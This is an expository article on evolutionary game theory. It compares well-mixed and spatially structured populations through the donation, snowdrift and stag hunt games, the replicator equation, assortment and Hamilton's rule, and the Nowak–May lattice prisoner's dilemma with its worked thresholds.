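# Well-mixed and spatially structured populations in evolutionary game theory

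## Games, populations and the meaning of well-mixed

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. It took shape in the 1970s, when biologists wanted to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death, and economists, philosophers and cancer researchers have since adopted it. A model combines a game, which sets what each individual gains or loses in an encounter, with a rule for who meets whom and who copies or replaces whom. Under the simplest rule, everyone is equally likely to meet, and to copy or replace, everyone else, and the population is called *well-mixed*. In a *structured* population, each individual interacts only with certain others, such as those on adjacent squares of a grid, and the same game can have a different outcome.

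### Three games

A *payoff matrix* defines a game between two players who each have two possible moves. It is a grid of four numbers, each giving a player's payoff for one combination of its own move and its partner's.

In the *donation game*, a player either cooperates, paying a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, or defects, paying and giving nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player cooperates, it loses c and the defector gains b. As Hauert explains in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, a player does better by defecting whatever its partner does, yet two players who both defect earn less than if both had cooperated. The donation game is the simplest form of the *prisoner's dilemma*, which is any game in which defection is always the better reply but mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation.

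The *snowdrift game*, also known as hawk-dove or chicken, is named after a story about two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing the road takes labour c, and getting home is worth b to each driver. If both shovel, each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, the shoveller gets b − c and the idler gets b. If neither shovels, both get nothing. Each driver's best move is the opposite of the other's. Hauert regards this game as a biologically appealing alternative to the prisoner's dilemma, citing staphylococci that secrete an enzyme which destroys penicillin. The enzyme takes resources to make and also protects nearby bacteria, so a bacterium among producers gains by making less, while one with no producers nearby needs to make it to survive. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, point out that when c is greater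 than b but less than 2b, a lone shoveller makes a net loss and the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

In a *coordination game*, the best reply is to do the same as the partner. The usual example is the *stag hunt*, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all keep to their posts to catch a deer. In Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), two players who hunt stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a player who hunts hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does. Hunting hare is therefore free of risk, but hunting stag yields more if the partner can be relied on.

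| Own move / partner's move | Donation game | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (stag) / cooperate (stag) | b − c | b − c/2 | 4 |
| Cooperate (stag) / defect (hare) | −c | b − c | 0 |
| Defect (hare) / cooperate (stag) | b | b | 3 |
| Defect (hare) / defect (hare) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

### Strategies without reasoning

Classical game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, is about what rational players would choose. Its main solution concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing its own move alone. In evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit their strategies from a parent or copy them from others, and need not choose anything. Strategies with higher payoffs spread because the individuals using them leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Coggan and Page (2022), in *The role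 of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, warn that the terms "player" and "dilemma", taken from classical game theory, are misleading because they suggest sentient beings with goals. In cancer modelling, their own field, a strategy is a trait of a cell, such as whether it produces a growth factor.

Payoff means reproductive success when strategies are inherited, but when people copy strategies, it means whatever leads them to imitate each other, which may or may not go along with having more children. The mathematics can be identical in both cases even where the conclusions differ.

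Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, brought the central concept of the field into wide use. An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, is a strategy that, once common, a small group playing another strategy cannot invade. To make this exact, write E(S, M) for the payoff to strategy S against strategy M. Suppose that a small share ε of the population plays M, that everyone else plays S, and that pairs form at random. The average payoffs are then

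- for an S-player, (1 − ε)E(S, S) + εE(S, M);
- for an M-player, (1 − ε)E(M, S) + εE(M, M).

When ε is tiny, the comparison depends on the terms in (1 − ε) unless they are equal. So S is an ESS if, for every other strategy M, either E(S, S) > E(M, S), or E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

Maynard Smith and Price tested the idea in simulated contests between five styles of fighting. "Hawks", which always used dangerous tactics, averaged −19.5 against one another, while a "Mouse", which fled as soon as its opponent turned dangerous, averaged 19.5 against a Hawk. Mice can therefore invade a population of Hawks. "Retaliator", which fought harmlessly unless provoked, fared best. It scored 29.0 against its own kind, no other style scored more against it, and Maynard Smith and Price classed it as an ESS. It narrowly fails the exact definition they give later in the article, because a Mouse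 also scored 29.0 against a Retaliator, and Retaliators and Mice both scored 29.0 against a Mouse. Selection therefore does not remove a few Mice, and their numbers can drift.

Defection is an ESS in the donation game, because a defector among defectors gets 0 and a cooperator among them gets −c. Cooperation is not an ESS, because a defector among cooperators gets b and a cooperator gets only b − c. In the snowdrift game neither pure strategy is an ESS, and in the stag hunt both are. These results assume random pairing, as Skyrms shows with an extreme case in *Evolution*. If cooperators met only cooperators, a few of them could invade a population of defectors, since they would earn b − c from each other while the defectors earned nothing.

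### The replicator equation

Predicting where a population will go from an arbitrary starting mixture requires an equation of motion; it is not enough to know that a strategy resists a small invasion. Taylor and Jonker (1978) supplied this equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. With two strategies, the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let a population contain n_C cooperators and n_D defectors, N individuals in all, and let x = n_C/N be the cooperators' share. Offspring have the same strategy as their parent. Each type grows at a rate equal to its average payoff, f_C for cooperators and f_D for defectors. With a prime for the rate of change over time,

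n_C' = f_C n_C and n_D' = f_D n_D.

Adding the two gives N' = f̄N, where f̄ = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D is the average payoff in the whole population. Differentiating x = n_C/N then gives

x' = x(f_C − f̄).

A strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. Substituting the expression for f̄ turns f_C − f̄ into (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and so

x' = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

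This is the *replicator equation* for two strategies. The sign of f_C − f_D determines whether the proportion of cooperators rises or falls. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when either type is rare and stops it when one is absent, because a strategy that nobody has cannot be inherited or copied.

So far the algebra would hold for any pattern of encounters. The pattern matters only when one writes down f_C and f_D. Let p_C be the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and p_D the chance that a defector's partner is one. In the donation game f_C = b p_C − c and f_D = b p_D. Random encounters enter at the next line:

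p_C = p_D = x.

A player meets a cooperator with probability x, "regardless of a focal individual's strategy", in the wording of *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature*. Taylor and Jonker made the same assumption by letting an individual's payoff depend only on its own strategy and the mix of strategies in the population. Without this assumption, the payoff difference in the donation game would be b(p_C − p_D) − c, which can be positive if cooperators meet each other often enough.

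Copying leads to the same equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a rule that Karl Schlag analysed in 1998. Each player picks another at random from the whole population and compares payoffs from the last round. If the other player did better, the first switches to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators and defectors are compared at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and the average net gain in cooperators per comparison is proportional to f_C − f_D. Multiplying the two gives the replicator equation, up to a constant that sets the speed. In this version, random mixing determines whom people copy as well as whom they play. Either way, the equation describes a very large population, in which the effects of chance on individuals average out.

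### What happens in each game

**Donation game.** With p_C = p_D = x the payoffs are f_C = xb − c and f_D = xb. The benefit cancels, because both types receive it equally often, and f_C − f_D = −c at every value of x. The replicator equation becomes

x' = −c x(1 − x).

Cooperators decline from any starting share below 1, however large b is. The solution is x(t) = 1/(1 + K e^(ct)), where K is the initial ratio of defectors to cooperators. If c = 1 and half the population cooperates at the start, then K = 1 and the cooperators' share is about 27 per cent at time 1, 12 per cent at time 2 and 0.7 per cent at time 5. The average payoff, x(b − c), falls with it. For b = 3 it drops from 1 to roughly 0.013 by time 5, so selection leaves almost everyone earning less than at the start. Coggan and Page multiply the right-hand side of the differential equation by a factor w, the strength of selection.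 A smaller w slows the decline but does not prevent it.

The gap is constant at −c only in the donation game. In other prisoner's dilemmas it varies with x but is always negative, so cooperation still disappears.

**Snowdrift game.** A cooperator now earns b − c/2 with probability x and b − c with probability 1 − x, which comes to f_C = b − c + cx/2. A defector earns f_D = xb. The difference is

f_C − f_D = (b − c) − x(b − c/2).

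This is positive when cooperators are very rare, negative when nearly everyone cooperates, and zero at

x* = (b − c)/(b − c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c).

The cooperators' share rises when it is below x* and falls when it is above, so the population settles at x* from any starting mixture that contains both types. With b = 2 and c = 1, the stable share is two thirds, and it shrinks towards zero as the cost approaches the benefit. Taylor and Jonker note that such a state can mean either that two thirds of the individuals always cooperate or that all of them cooperate two thirds of the time.

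The dilemma remains when cooperators and defectors coexist. At x* = 2/3 both types earn 4/3, but everyone would earn 3/2 if all cooperated. Hauert therefore calls the snowdrift game a relaxed social dilemma.

**Stag hunt.** Let x be the share of stag hunters. A stag hunter earns 4x on average and a hare hunter always earns 3, so

x' = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

The difference 4x − 3 is zero at x = 3/4, but this rest point is unstable. A population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters ends with only stag hunters, but one that starts with 70 per cent ends with none, and everyone earns 3 instead of 4. Skyrms observes that under the replicator equation, a population of almost all hare hunters cannot reach the better outcome, because a few stag hunters who meet partners at random will mostly hunt alone.

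Three quarters of all possible starting shares lead to hare hunting here. Hare is called *risk-dominant* because a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare would expect a payoff of 3 from hare and only 2 from stag.

### Well-mixed and structured populations

Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, define a well-mixed population as one in which any two individuals interact with the same probability. In evolutionary models, the term also means that every individual is equally likely to be the model or the replacement for every other, as in the copying rule above. Individuals need not physically move about, but there can be no lasting pattern of contact between them. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) describes the consequence as the absence of special bonds between the individuals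 who interact.

A well-mixed population can be finite. In a population of N individuals, i of them cooperators, a cooperator has i − 1 cooperators among its N − 1 possible partners because it cannot play against itself, while a defector has i. In the donation game, a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's is therefore −c − b/(N − 1). With b = 3 and c = 1, this difference is −1.3 in a population of 11 and −1.03 in a population of 101. Cooperators in a small well-mixed group are at a slightly greater disadvantage than in the replicator equation, but the discrepancy shrinks as N grows. Chance also matters in a finite population, where a type with lower payoffs can occasionally take over.

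In a structured population, each individual interacts with, and copies or competes with, only certain others. Researchers usually describe such a population as a *network*, or graph, in which each point is an individual and lines join those who deal with one another. Two individuals joined by a line are *neighbours*, and the number of neighbours an individual has is its *degree*, written k. A well-mixed population is the special case of a complete network, in which everyone is a neighbour of everyone else and k = N − 1. The star is at the opposite extreme, with very unequal degrees, because one central individual has N − 1 neighbours and each of the others has only one.

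In a *regular* network, all individuals have the same degree. The most familiar kind is the *regular lattice*, a repeating grid such as a chessboard, where each square away from the edge has four neighbours if only shared sides count and eight if corners also count. Cooperators can survive in clusters on such a lattice, even in a prisoner's dilemma. In a *random regular network*, everyone might also have exactly four neighbours, but the ties are otherwise placed at random, so an individual's neighbours may be in quite different parts of the network.

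## Why evolutionary models began with random encounters

The well-mixed population, in which individuals are matched at random, is an assumption of evolutionary game theory, though accounts of spatial games often attribute it to classical game theory. The classical theory of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Nash concerns particular players, such as two firms setting prices or the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma. The game itself specifies who takes part, so there is no population to mix and no question of who meets whom.

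### Nash's unpublished passage

Nash gave two interpretations of his equilibrium near the end of his 1950 Princeton thesis. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize, discusses both. In the interpretation that became standard, rational players who know the whole game play it once. The other, which Nash called "mass-action", describes a population.

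Under the mass-action interpretation, each position in the game has its own population, for example one of buyers and one of sellers. A random member of each population plays each time. Participants need not understand the game or reason about it, and only learn from experience the average payoff of each move. Since people in different positions do not collude, the chance of any combination of moves is the product of the shares of people who use them. If 60 per cent of buyers and 50 per cent of sellers haggle, two hagglers meet in 30 per cent of encounters. Multiplying the shares in this way assumes random matching. Nash then argued that people who know the average payoff of each move will use only the best ones, which is the condition for an equilibrium. A mixed strategy can therefore describe the share of a population that uses each move, without any individual having to choose at random.

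Nash gave no equation for how the proportions change, and he did not include the passage in any of his publications. Selten says, in remarks included by Kuhn and colleagues, that Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know how their evolutionarily stable strategy related to Nash's equilibrium.

In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) credits work by Robert MacArthur and William Hamilton on the sex ratio, in which the best proportion of sons for one parent depends on what other parents produce. He contrasts this with Richard Lewontin's 1961 attempt to apply game theory to evolution, in which a whole species plays against nature and individuals do not play each other.

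Maynard Smith and Price assumed random encounters without saying so. To judge whether Hawks were stable, they looked only at payoffs against Hawks, because in a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, an animal of any type would almost always face one. This reasoning fails if the few Mice tend to meet each other. A year later, Maynard Smith wrote the assumption into a formula, weighting the payoff against each strategy by its share of the population and using the same weights for every type. In 1978, Taylor and Jonker assumed that payoff depends only on a player's own strategy and the overall mix of strategies, which also covers cases where individuals do not meet in pairs. Cressman and Apaloo (2016) say that the field initially emphasized random, one-time interactions between pairs, and that later work extended this to non-random interactions.

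### Three assumptions that travel together

The replicator equation usually rests on three assumptions. The first two together define a well-mixed population, and the third is additional.

- *Random partners.* Everyone faces the same mix of opponents, so the payoff to each strategy depends only on x, the cooperators' share.
- *Global copying or competition.* Anyone may imitate or replace anyone else, so success depends on how a strategy's payoff compares with the average of the whole population, and not with that of a neighbourhood.
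- *An infinite population.* The share x changes smoothly, chance averages out, and an individual's own strategy has no effect on the mix it faces.

Assuming random encounters reduces the number of states a model has to track. A network of N individuals who each cooperate or defect has 2^N possible arrangements, which is 1,024 for ten individuals and about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred. If position does not matter, it is enough to count the cooperators, which leaves 11 states for ten individuals and 101 for a hundred. In an infinite population, one only needs to track the fraction of cooperators, x, and its equation can often be solved explicitly, as in the donation game.

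Mixing also let biologists predict where a population would settle without solving any equation of motion. Taylor and Jonker proved that a *regular* ESS is stable under the replicator equation, meaning that a population returns to it after a small disturbance. An ESS is regular if strategies absent from it earn strictly less than those present, and if a group that uses the present strategies in different proportions does strictly worse once it has entered the population in small numbers. ESSs are regular for nearly all payoff functions. After a large disturbance, the population may not return. In the stag hunt, for example, all-stag and all-hare are both regular ESSs, and each attracts only some starting mixtures. This contradicts Taylor and Jonker's further statement that, with payoffs from random pairing, the population returns even after a large disturbance. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003),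 in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the correct condition, which is that an ESS attracts every mixture of all the strategies if it contains all of them itself.

With two strategies, a rest point is stable in this way exactly when it is an ESS, but with three it can be stable without being an ESS. Taylor and Jonker give a game with a stable rest point at which the three strategies have shares of 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35. A small group that uses only the first two, in the ratio 18 to 17, earns more on average than the residents, so the rest point is not an ESS. But within that group, the second strategy earns more than the first, so the group's composition changes as it grows, and the population circles back to the rest point. The theorem depends on continuous time, because when generations are discrete, a population can overshoot an ESS and move away from it.

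Mixing does not guarantee that a population reaches a Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund show this with a game of rock-scissors-paper in which the payoff is −1 for a loss and only 0.55 for a win. The only equilibrium is an even mix of the three strategies, but a population that starts from any other mixture of all three spirals away from it, with each strategy becoming common in turn. Blume's *Population Games* (1996) surveys models that make Nash's mass action explicit and also finds that long-run behaviour only sometimes matches a Nash equilibrium.

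Random encounters also suited the biological question Maynard Smith and Price were asking, which was whether individual advantage could restrain fighting without any appeal to the good of the species. If relatives met often, or groups flourished or died out together, either could also explain restraint. Random pairing in one large population rules out both explanations, so if restrained fighters still do best, the cause must be how their payoffs depend on what others do. The well-mixed model is a useful baseline for the same reason, because a researcher can run the same game with and without a network and attribute the difference to the network, provided nothing else has changed.

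Another reason was the lack of data on who meets whom. Maynard Smith and Price cite field observations of snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, mule deer that do not strike an exposed flank, and oryx that kneel to fight. These observations describe how the animals fight but not which individuals meet. A network model would have needed a real or invented map of contacts for each species.

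### Ten players instead of infinitely many

*Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (Bernergård and Wärneryd, 2011) drops the assumption of an infinite population and keeps the other two. It uses a coordination game in which two players earn 1 each if they make the same move and nothing otherwise. In an infinite population split evenly between the two moves, everyone meets each type half the time. Both moves earn 1/2 on average, so nobody gains by switching and the even split is an equilibrium.

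In a population of ten, with five players using each move, a player has nine possible partners because it cannot meet itself. Four are of its own type and five are of the other. It meets its own type with probability 4/9 and earns 4/9 on average, but it would earn 5/9 by switching. Every player could gain this way, so the even split is not an equilibrium. In an evenly split population of n players, the probability of meeting one's own type is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), and the gain from switching is 1/(n − 1). With 100 players the gain is only about 0.01, but it is above zero in any finite population. Bernergård and Wärneryd therefore call the even split an artifact of the infinite population.

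The same correction helps stabilize an equilibrium in games where players do better by choosing different moves. In another of their examples, two players who choose the same move earn nothing. When their moves differ, the player using the first move earns 2 and the player using the second earns 1. At equilibrium, two thirds of players use the first move. With nine players, this mixture survives because anyone who switched would earn less. Each of the six players using the first move earns 2 × 3/8 = 0.75 and would get 5/8 by switching. Each of the other three also earns 0.75 and would get 0.5 by switching.

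Bernergård and Wärneryd prove that in games with two strategies, a mixed equilibrium has a counterpart in a finite population if and only if it is *neutrally stable*, leaving aside fractions that a whole number of players cannot produce. Neutral stability is a weaker form of the ESS condition, under which residents must do at least as well as a small group of invaders. The equivalence does not hold for games with three strategies. Increasing the population does not always remove the difference between finite and infinite models. Neill's *Evolutionary stability for large populations* defines stability for arbitrarily large finite populations and gives games in which the result differs from the infinite-population ESS.

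### Local copying with random partners

Copying can also be local while partners remain random. Suppose members of a very large population draw new partners from the whole population in every round but copy only a few fixed neighbours, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Neighbours come to resemble each other, but this does not affect anyone's payoff. In the donation game, whenever two neighbours of different types compare payoffs, the defector's is still higher by c on average.

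Cooperation therefore still declines, as in the well-mixed model, but more slowly, because neighbours with different strategies are found mainly where clusters meet. In the snowdrift game, the payoff difference still changes sign at the same share x*, so the population still moves towards that share. Under this rule, local copying alone changes how fast the population moves but not in which direction. Clusters help cooperators only if they also affect whom cooperators play.

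### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

The remaining possibility is to keep the population infinite and copying global, but let partners be non-random. Suppose that with probability r an individual meets its own type, and that otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates is then p_C = r + (1 − r)x, and for a defector it is p_D = (1 − r)x. The difference between them is r, whatever the value of x. This is the *assortment*, the excess probability of meeting one's own type. In the donation game,

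f_C − f_D = b(p_C − p_D) − c = rb − c,

and the replicator equation becomes

x' = x(1 − x)(rb − c).

Cooperation spreads from any starting share above zero when rb exceeds c, and declines when rb is less than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is r = 1/3. If r = 0.4 and only 1 per cent of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another with probability 0.406 and earns 0.218, while a defector earns 0.018. Encounters are random when r = 0. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bergstrom uses this kind of assortativity index in a general treatment of individuals "hard-wired" to cooperate or defect.

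The formula also covers a finite well-mixed population, where r = −1/(N − 1) because a player cannot meet itself. Putting this into rb − c gives the payoff difference found earlier for such populations, −c − b/(N − 1). In the example with ten players, r is 4/9 − 5/9 = −1/9.

Assortment also changes the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, the share that stag hunters need in order to spread falls from 3/4 at r = 0 to 1/2 at r = 1/2, and above r = 3/4 they can spread even when very rare. In the snowdrift game with b = 2 and c = 1, the stable share of cooperators rises from two thirds at r = 0 to about 78 per cent at r = 0.1, and defectors disappear once r reaches 1/4.

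The condition rb > c is known as *Hamilton's rule*, and the reasoning behind it is older than evolutionary game theory. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, asked how selection could favour an act that harms the individual performing it. His answer was based on *inclusive fitness*, which is an individual's own reproductive success, without the help or harm it receives from others, plus its effects on others' success, each multiplied by a coefficient of relationship r. The coefficient is the expected fraction of the other individual's genes that are copies of its own by common descent, which is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. An act that lowers the actor's reproductive success by c and raises a relative's by b changes the actor's inclusive fitness by rb − c, so helping a full sibling increases it if b is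 more than twice c, and helping a cousin increases it if b is more than eight times c.

Hamilton's r equals the assortment r in the simple case where offspring inherit their strategy from a single parent, and a partner has the same strategy by common descent with probability r and is otherwise drawn at random. The probabilities p_C and p_D are then exactly those given above. Assortment does not require kinship, however, since individuals who recognise and seek out their own type could produce the same value of r.

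Hamilton also saw how kinship could produce assortment without recognition. If organisms cannot or do not move far from where they were born, each lives among its relatives. He called such populations "viscous" and expected giving to be most common and most developed in them, while unrestrained competition would be typical of freely mixing species. He considered this a rough, qualitative prediction, partly because his mathematics assumed random mating, which is unlikely in a viscous population. Relatives who stay close together also compete for the same places, which can cancel the benefit of helping. The result rb − c above avoids this problem only because it assumes that competition is global. It also treats r as a fixed number, whereas on a network r depends on how strategies have spread and has to be calculated.

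### Where random mixing is a fair description

Random mixing is a reasonable approximation when a population is large, individuals change partners many times before strategies change much, and offspring or imitators are as likely to appear far away as nearby. Bacteria in a well-shaken flask come close to meeting these conditions. The equations also fit some populations without pairwise meetings, because payoffs depend only on how many individuals choose each strategy. Sandholm's survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) gives the example of commuters choosing between routes, where the delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it, not on who they are.

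How much non-random mixing it takes to change the outcome depends on the game. In the donation game with global competition, the well-mixed prediction that cooperation declines holds when r is below c/b. If the benefit is twice the cost, the prediction holds for any r below one half. If the benefit is twenty times the cost, cooperation stops declining at r = 0.05 and increases at higher values. A small amount of clustering might therefore be safe to ignore in one study but decide the outcome in another.

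The assumption of random encounters is doubtful for some of the animals that biologists first modelled. Maynard Smith illustrates his theory with two birds contesting a territory and two individuals competing for rank in a peck order. Territorial birds often have the same neighbours for a whole season, and a peck order can form only among animals that meet repeatedly. Maynard Smith lists the effects of earlier contests with the same opponent among the complications he ignored.

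## How a prisoner's dilemma plays out on a square lattice

In *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square lattice. The players never move, remember nothing, and play a prisoner's dilemma only with those next to them. Cooperators always die out when this game is played in a well-mixed population, but they can persist indefinitely on the lattice. Robert Axelrod had already put players on a grid in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, where neighbours met repeatedly and could retaliate against a defector. Nowak and Sigmund point out in *Games on Grids* (1999) that Nowak and May's cooperators persist even though no one can retaliate.

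### The rules

Each cell of the lattice holds one player, either a cooperator or a defector. A player's neighbours are the players in the eight surrounding cells. The edges wrap around, so the last column adjoins the first and every player has eight neighbours. Each round has two steps.

1. Every player plays each neighbour once and adds up the payoffs. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector earns b from a cooperator, with b greater than 1, and the cooperator earns 0. Two defectors earn 0.
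2. Every player adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its eight neighbours. All players do this at the same moment, an assumption that other researchers soon disputed.

Here b is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, measured against a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation, so it has a different meaning from the b in the donation game. There is no separate cost c, because cooperators and defectors both earn 0 against a defector. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, note that this borderline case is sometimes called a "weak" prisoner's dilemma.

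In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns x per encounter and a defector earns bx. The replicator equation is then x' = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x), so cooperators decline from any starting share below 1.

On the lattice, a cooperator's score is the number of cooperators among its neighbours, and a defector's score is b times that number. The rule involves no chance, so the starting arrangement and b determine every later round. A player's next strategy depends on its neighbours' scores, which depend on the strategies of their own neighbours, so it depends on 25 cells in all. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, point out that a full table of the rule would need 2^25 entries, about 34 million, compared with 512 for Conway's Game of Life.

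Cooperators score whole numbers and defectors score multiples of b, so b matters only in determining which score is higher. For instance, a cooperator with 8 points outscores a defector with 5b points when b is below 8/5. Changing b without crossing such a threshold has no effect, so b = 1.61 and b = 1.66 produce identical histories from the same starting arrangement.

### Counting neighbours

*Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) uses the simplest version, in which each player plays only its eight neighbours. A lone cooperator among defectors scores 0, while each defector around it scores b, so the cooperator switches to defection in the next round.

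In a 2-by-2 block of cooperators, each has the other three as neighbours and scores 3. Defectors along the sides of the block touch two cooperators and score 2b, and those diagonally off its corners touch one and score b. If b is below 3/2, all these defectors score less than 3, and each copies a cooperator. The block grows to 4 by 4, then to 6 by 6, and so on. If b is above 3/2, every cooperator has a higher-scoring defector beside it, and the block disappears in one round.

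A 3-by-3 block can grow at higher values of b. Its central cooperator scores 8, those in the middle of each side score 5, and those at the corners score 3. A defector facing the middle of a side touches three cooperators and scores 3b, which is less than 5 if b is below 5/3. When b is between 3/2 and 5/3, the block therefore still expands from each side, but the four defectors diagonally off its corners do not switch. Each has only one cooperating neighbor, which scores 3, while the defectors beside it score 2b, which is more than 3. The 9 cooperators become 21, which fill a 5-by-5 square except for its corners. A 2-by-3 rectangle can also grow in this range. The two cooperators in the middle of its long sides score 5, and after one round it becomes a 3-by-4 rectangle.

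Now take a single defector among cooperators. It scores 8b, its neighbours score 7, and the cooperators beyond them score 8. Since b is greater than 1, all eight neighbours copy the defector, and the result is a 3-by-3 block of defectors. This success reduces the defectors' own payoffs. The one in the centre now touches no cooperators and scores 0, those in the middle of each side touch three and score 3b, and those at the corners touch five and score 5b. What happens next depends on b:

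- Below 6/5, all but the central defector switch back, and the block alternates between one defector and nine.
- Between 6/5 and 7/5, the block shrinks to a cross of five defectors, then to one, and the cycle starts again.
- Between 7/5 and 8/5, the block stays as it is.
- Above 8/5, it grows to 5 by 5.

The threshold of 8/5 comes from the corners of the block. A cooperator next to a corner also borders cooperators farther out that score the maximum of 8, so it becomes a defector only if the corner defector's score, 5b, exceeds 8.

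Along the side of a larger block of defectors, away from its corners, the best defectors score only 3b. The cooperators facing them each touch three defectors and five cooperators, and score 5. The defectors on the side switch to cooperation if 3b is less than 5, which means b is below 5/3 ≈ 1.667. A large block gains at its corners when b is above 8/5 = 1.6, so between these two values it gains at its corners and loses along its sides at the same time.

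Both processes occur in the next round, which starts from the 5-by-5 block. Each corner defector converts all the cooperators it touches, so the block grows by one cell around each corner. The middle defector on each side touches no corner defector, and it copies one of the cooperators opposite. The resulting 41 defectors form a 7-by-7 square with a notch two cells deep in the middle of each side. The outline is now irregular, and further rounds create many more corners and short edges.

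### When players also play themselves

In the 1992 version, each player also plays against itself, which adds 1 to every cooperator's score and nothing to any defector's. Nowak and Sigmund connect the idea with Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which each strategy played against itself as well as against the others. Kolotev and colleagues suggest another justification, that a cell may stand for a group whose members also interact with one another.

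The counting is the same as before, with each cooperator's score raised by 1.

| Event | Defector's score | Cooperator's score, without / with self-play | Condition without self-play | Condition with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone defector converts its neighbours | 8b | 8 / 9 | b > 1 | b > 9/8 |
| A 2-by-2 block of cooperators grows | 2b | 3 / 4 | b < 3/2 | b < 2 |
| A large block of defectors gains at its corners | 5b | 8 / 9 | b > 8/5 | b > 9/5 |
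| Cooperators advance along a straight front | 3b | 5 / 6 | b < 5/3 | b < 2 |
| Defectors advance along a straight front | 3b | 8 / 9 | b > 8/3 | b > 3 |

When each player also plays against itself, defectors gain sites at corners if 5b exceeds 9 and lose sites along sides if 3b is below 6. Both types can therefore expand when b is between 1.8 and 2.

Both ranges, 1.6 to 1.667 and 1.8 to 2, appear in the literature, often with no note of which version is meant. Szabó and Fáth give them side by side. Nowak's chapter leaves out self-play and correctly gives the range as 8/5 to 5/3, but one passage prints the conditions as 5b > 9 and 3b < 6, which belong to the version with self-play. At b = 1.65, which is inside the chapter's range, 5b is only 8.25, so the first condition fails.

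Self-play also changes which clusters of cooperators can start to grow. Throughout the range in which both types advance, a 2-by-2 block of cooperators expands with self-play but disappears without it, so cooperators then need a larger cluster, such as the 2-by-3 rectangle.

A third pair of thresholds applies when players have only four neighbours, those that share a side with them. Without self-play, Nowak finds constantly shifting patterns for b between 4/3 and 3/2. The lower limit can be checked by following a single defector. It first converts its four neighbours, forming a cross. The defector at the end of each arm then touches three cooperators and scores 3b, while cooperators farther out score 4, so the cross grows if b is above 4/3. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer et al., 2002) derives thresholds for four neighbours analytically and obtains the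 same lower limit.

These ranges apply to the weak prisoner's dilemma. Szabó and Fáth report that the behaviour is qualitatively the same if a cooperator facing a defector gets slightly less than 0, but the donation game differs more from the weak form. In that game, with the same copying rule, eight neighbours and no self-play, a cooperator on a straight front receives five benefits and pays eight costs, while the defector opposite receives three benefits. Cooperators therefore advance if the benefit is more than four times the cost. A defector at the corner of a large block of defectors receives five benefits and competes with cooperators who receive eight and pay eight costs, so defectors gain there only if the benefit is less than 8/3 times the cost. No ratio of benefit to cost therefore lets cooperators advance along straight fronts while defectors gain at the corners of large blocks.

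### Shifting patterns and a steady share

For low values of b, simulations from a random start mostly settle into patterns that stand still or repeat. Nowak shows examples on a 100-by-100 lattice without self-play. At b = 1.10, most players cooperate, and the defectors form isolated lines and single cells that grow into blocks of nine and shrink back. At b = 1.35, the defectors form a connected network whose lines alternate between one and three cells thick. The thickness changes because a defector in a line one cell thick touches six cooperators and scores 6b. When b exceeds 4/3, this is more than 8, the highest score a cooperator can get, so the cooperators on both sides switch to defection. The outer defectors of the thicker line then score only 3b, less than the neighboring cooperators' 5, so they switch back.

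At b = 1.65, where both types can expand, the pattern never seems to settle. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide, break up and disappear while new ones form. One cluster of ten cooperators, which Nowak calls a "walker", moves through a region of defectors without growing, but a collision between two walkers can start a rapid expansion of cooperation. At b = 1.70, the pattern is almost static again, with a few clusters of cooperators among a large majority of defectors. Straight fronts do not move at this value, since cooperators advance only when b is below 5/3 and defectors only when it is above 8/3. *Spatial interactions on a grid*, a chapter of an open textbook, shows how to build and run the model.

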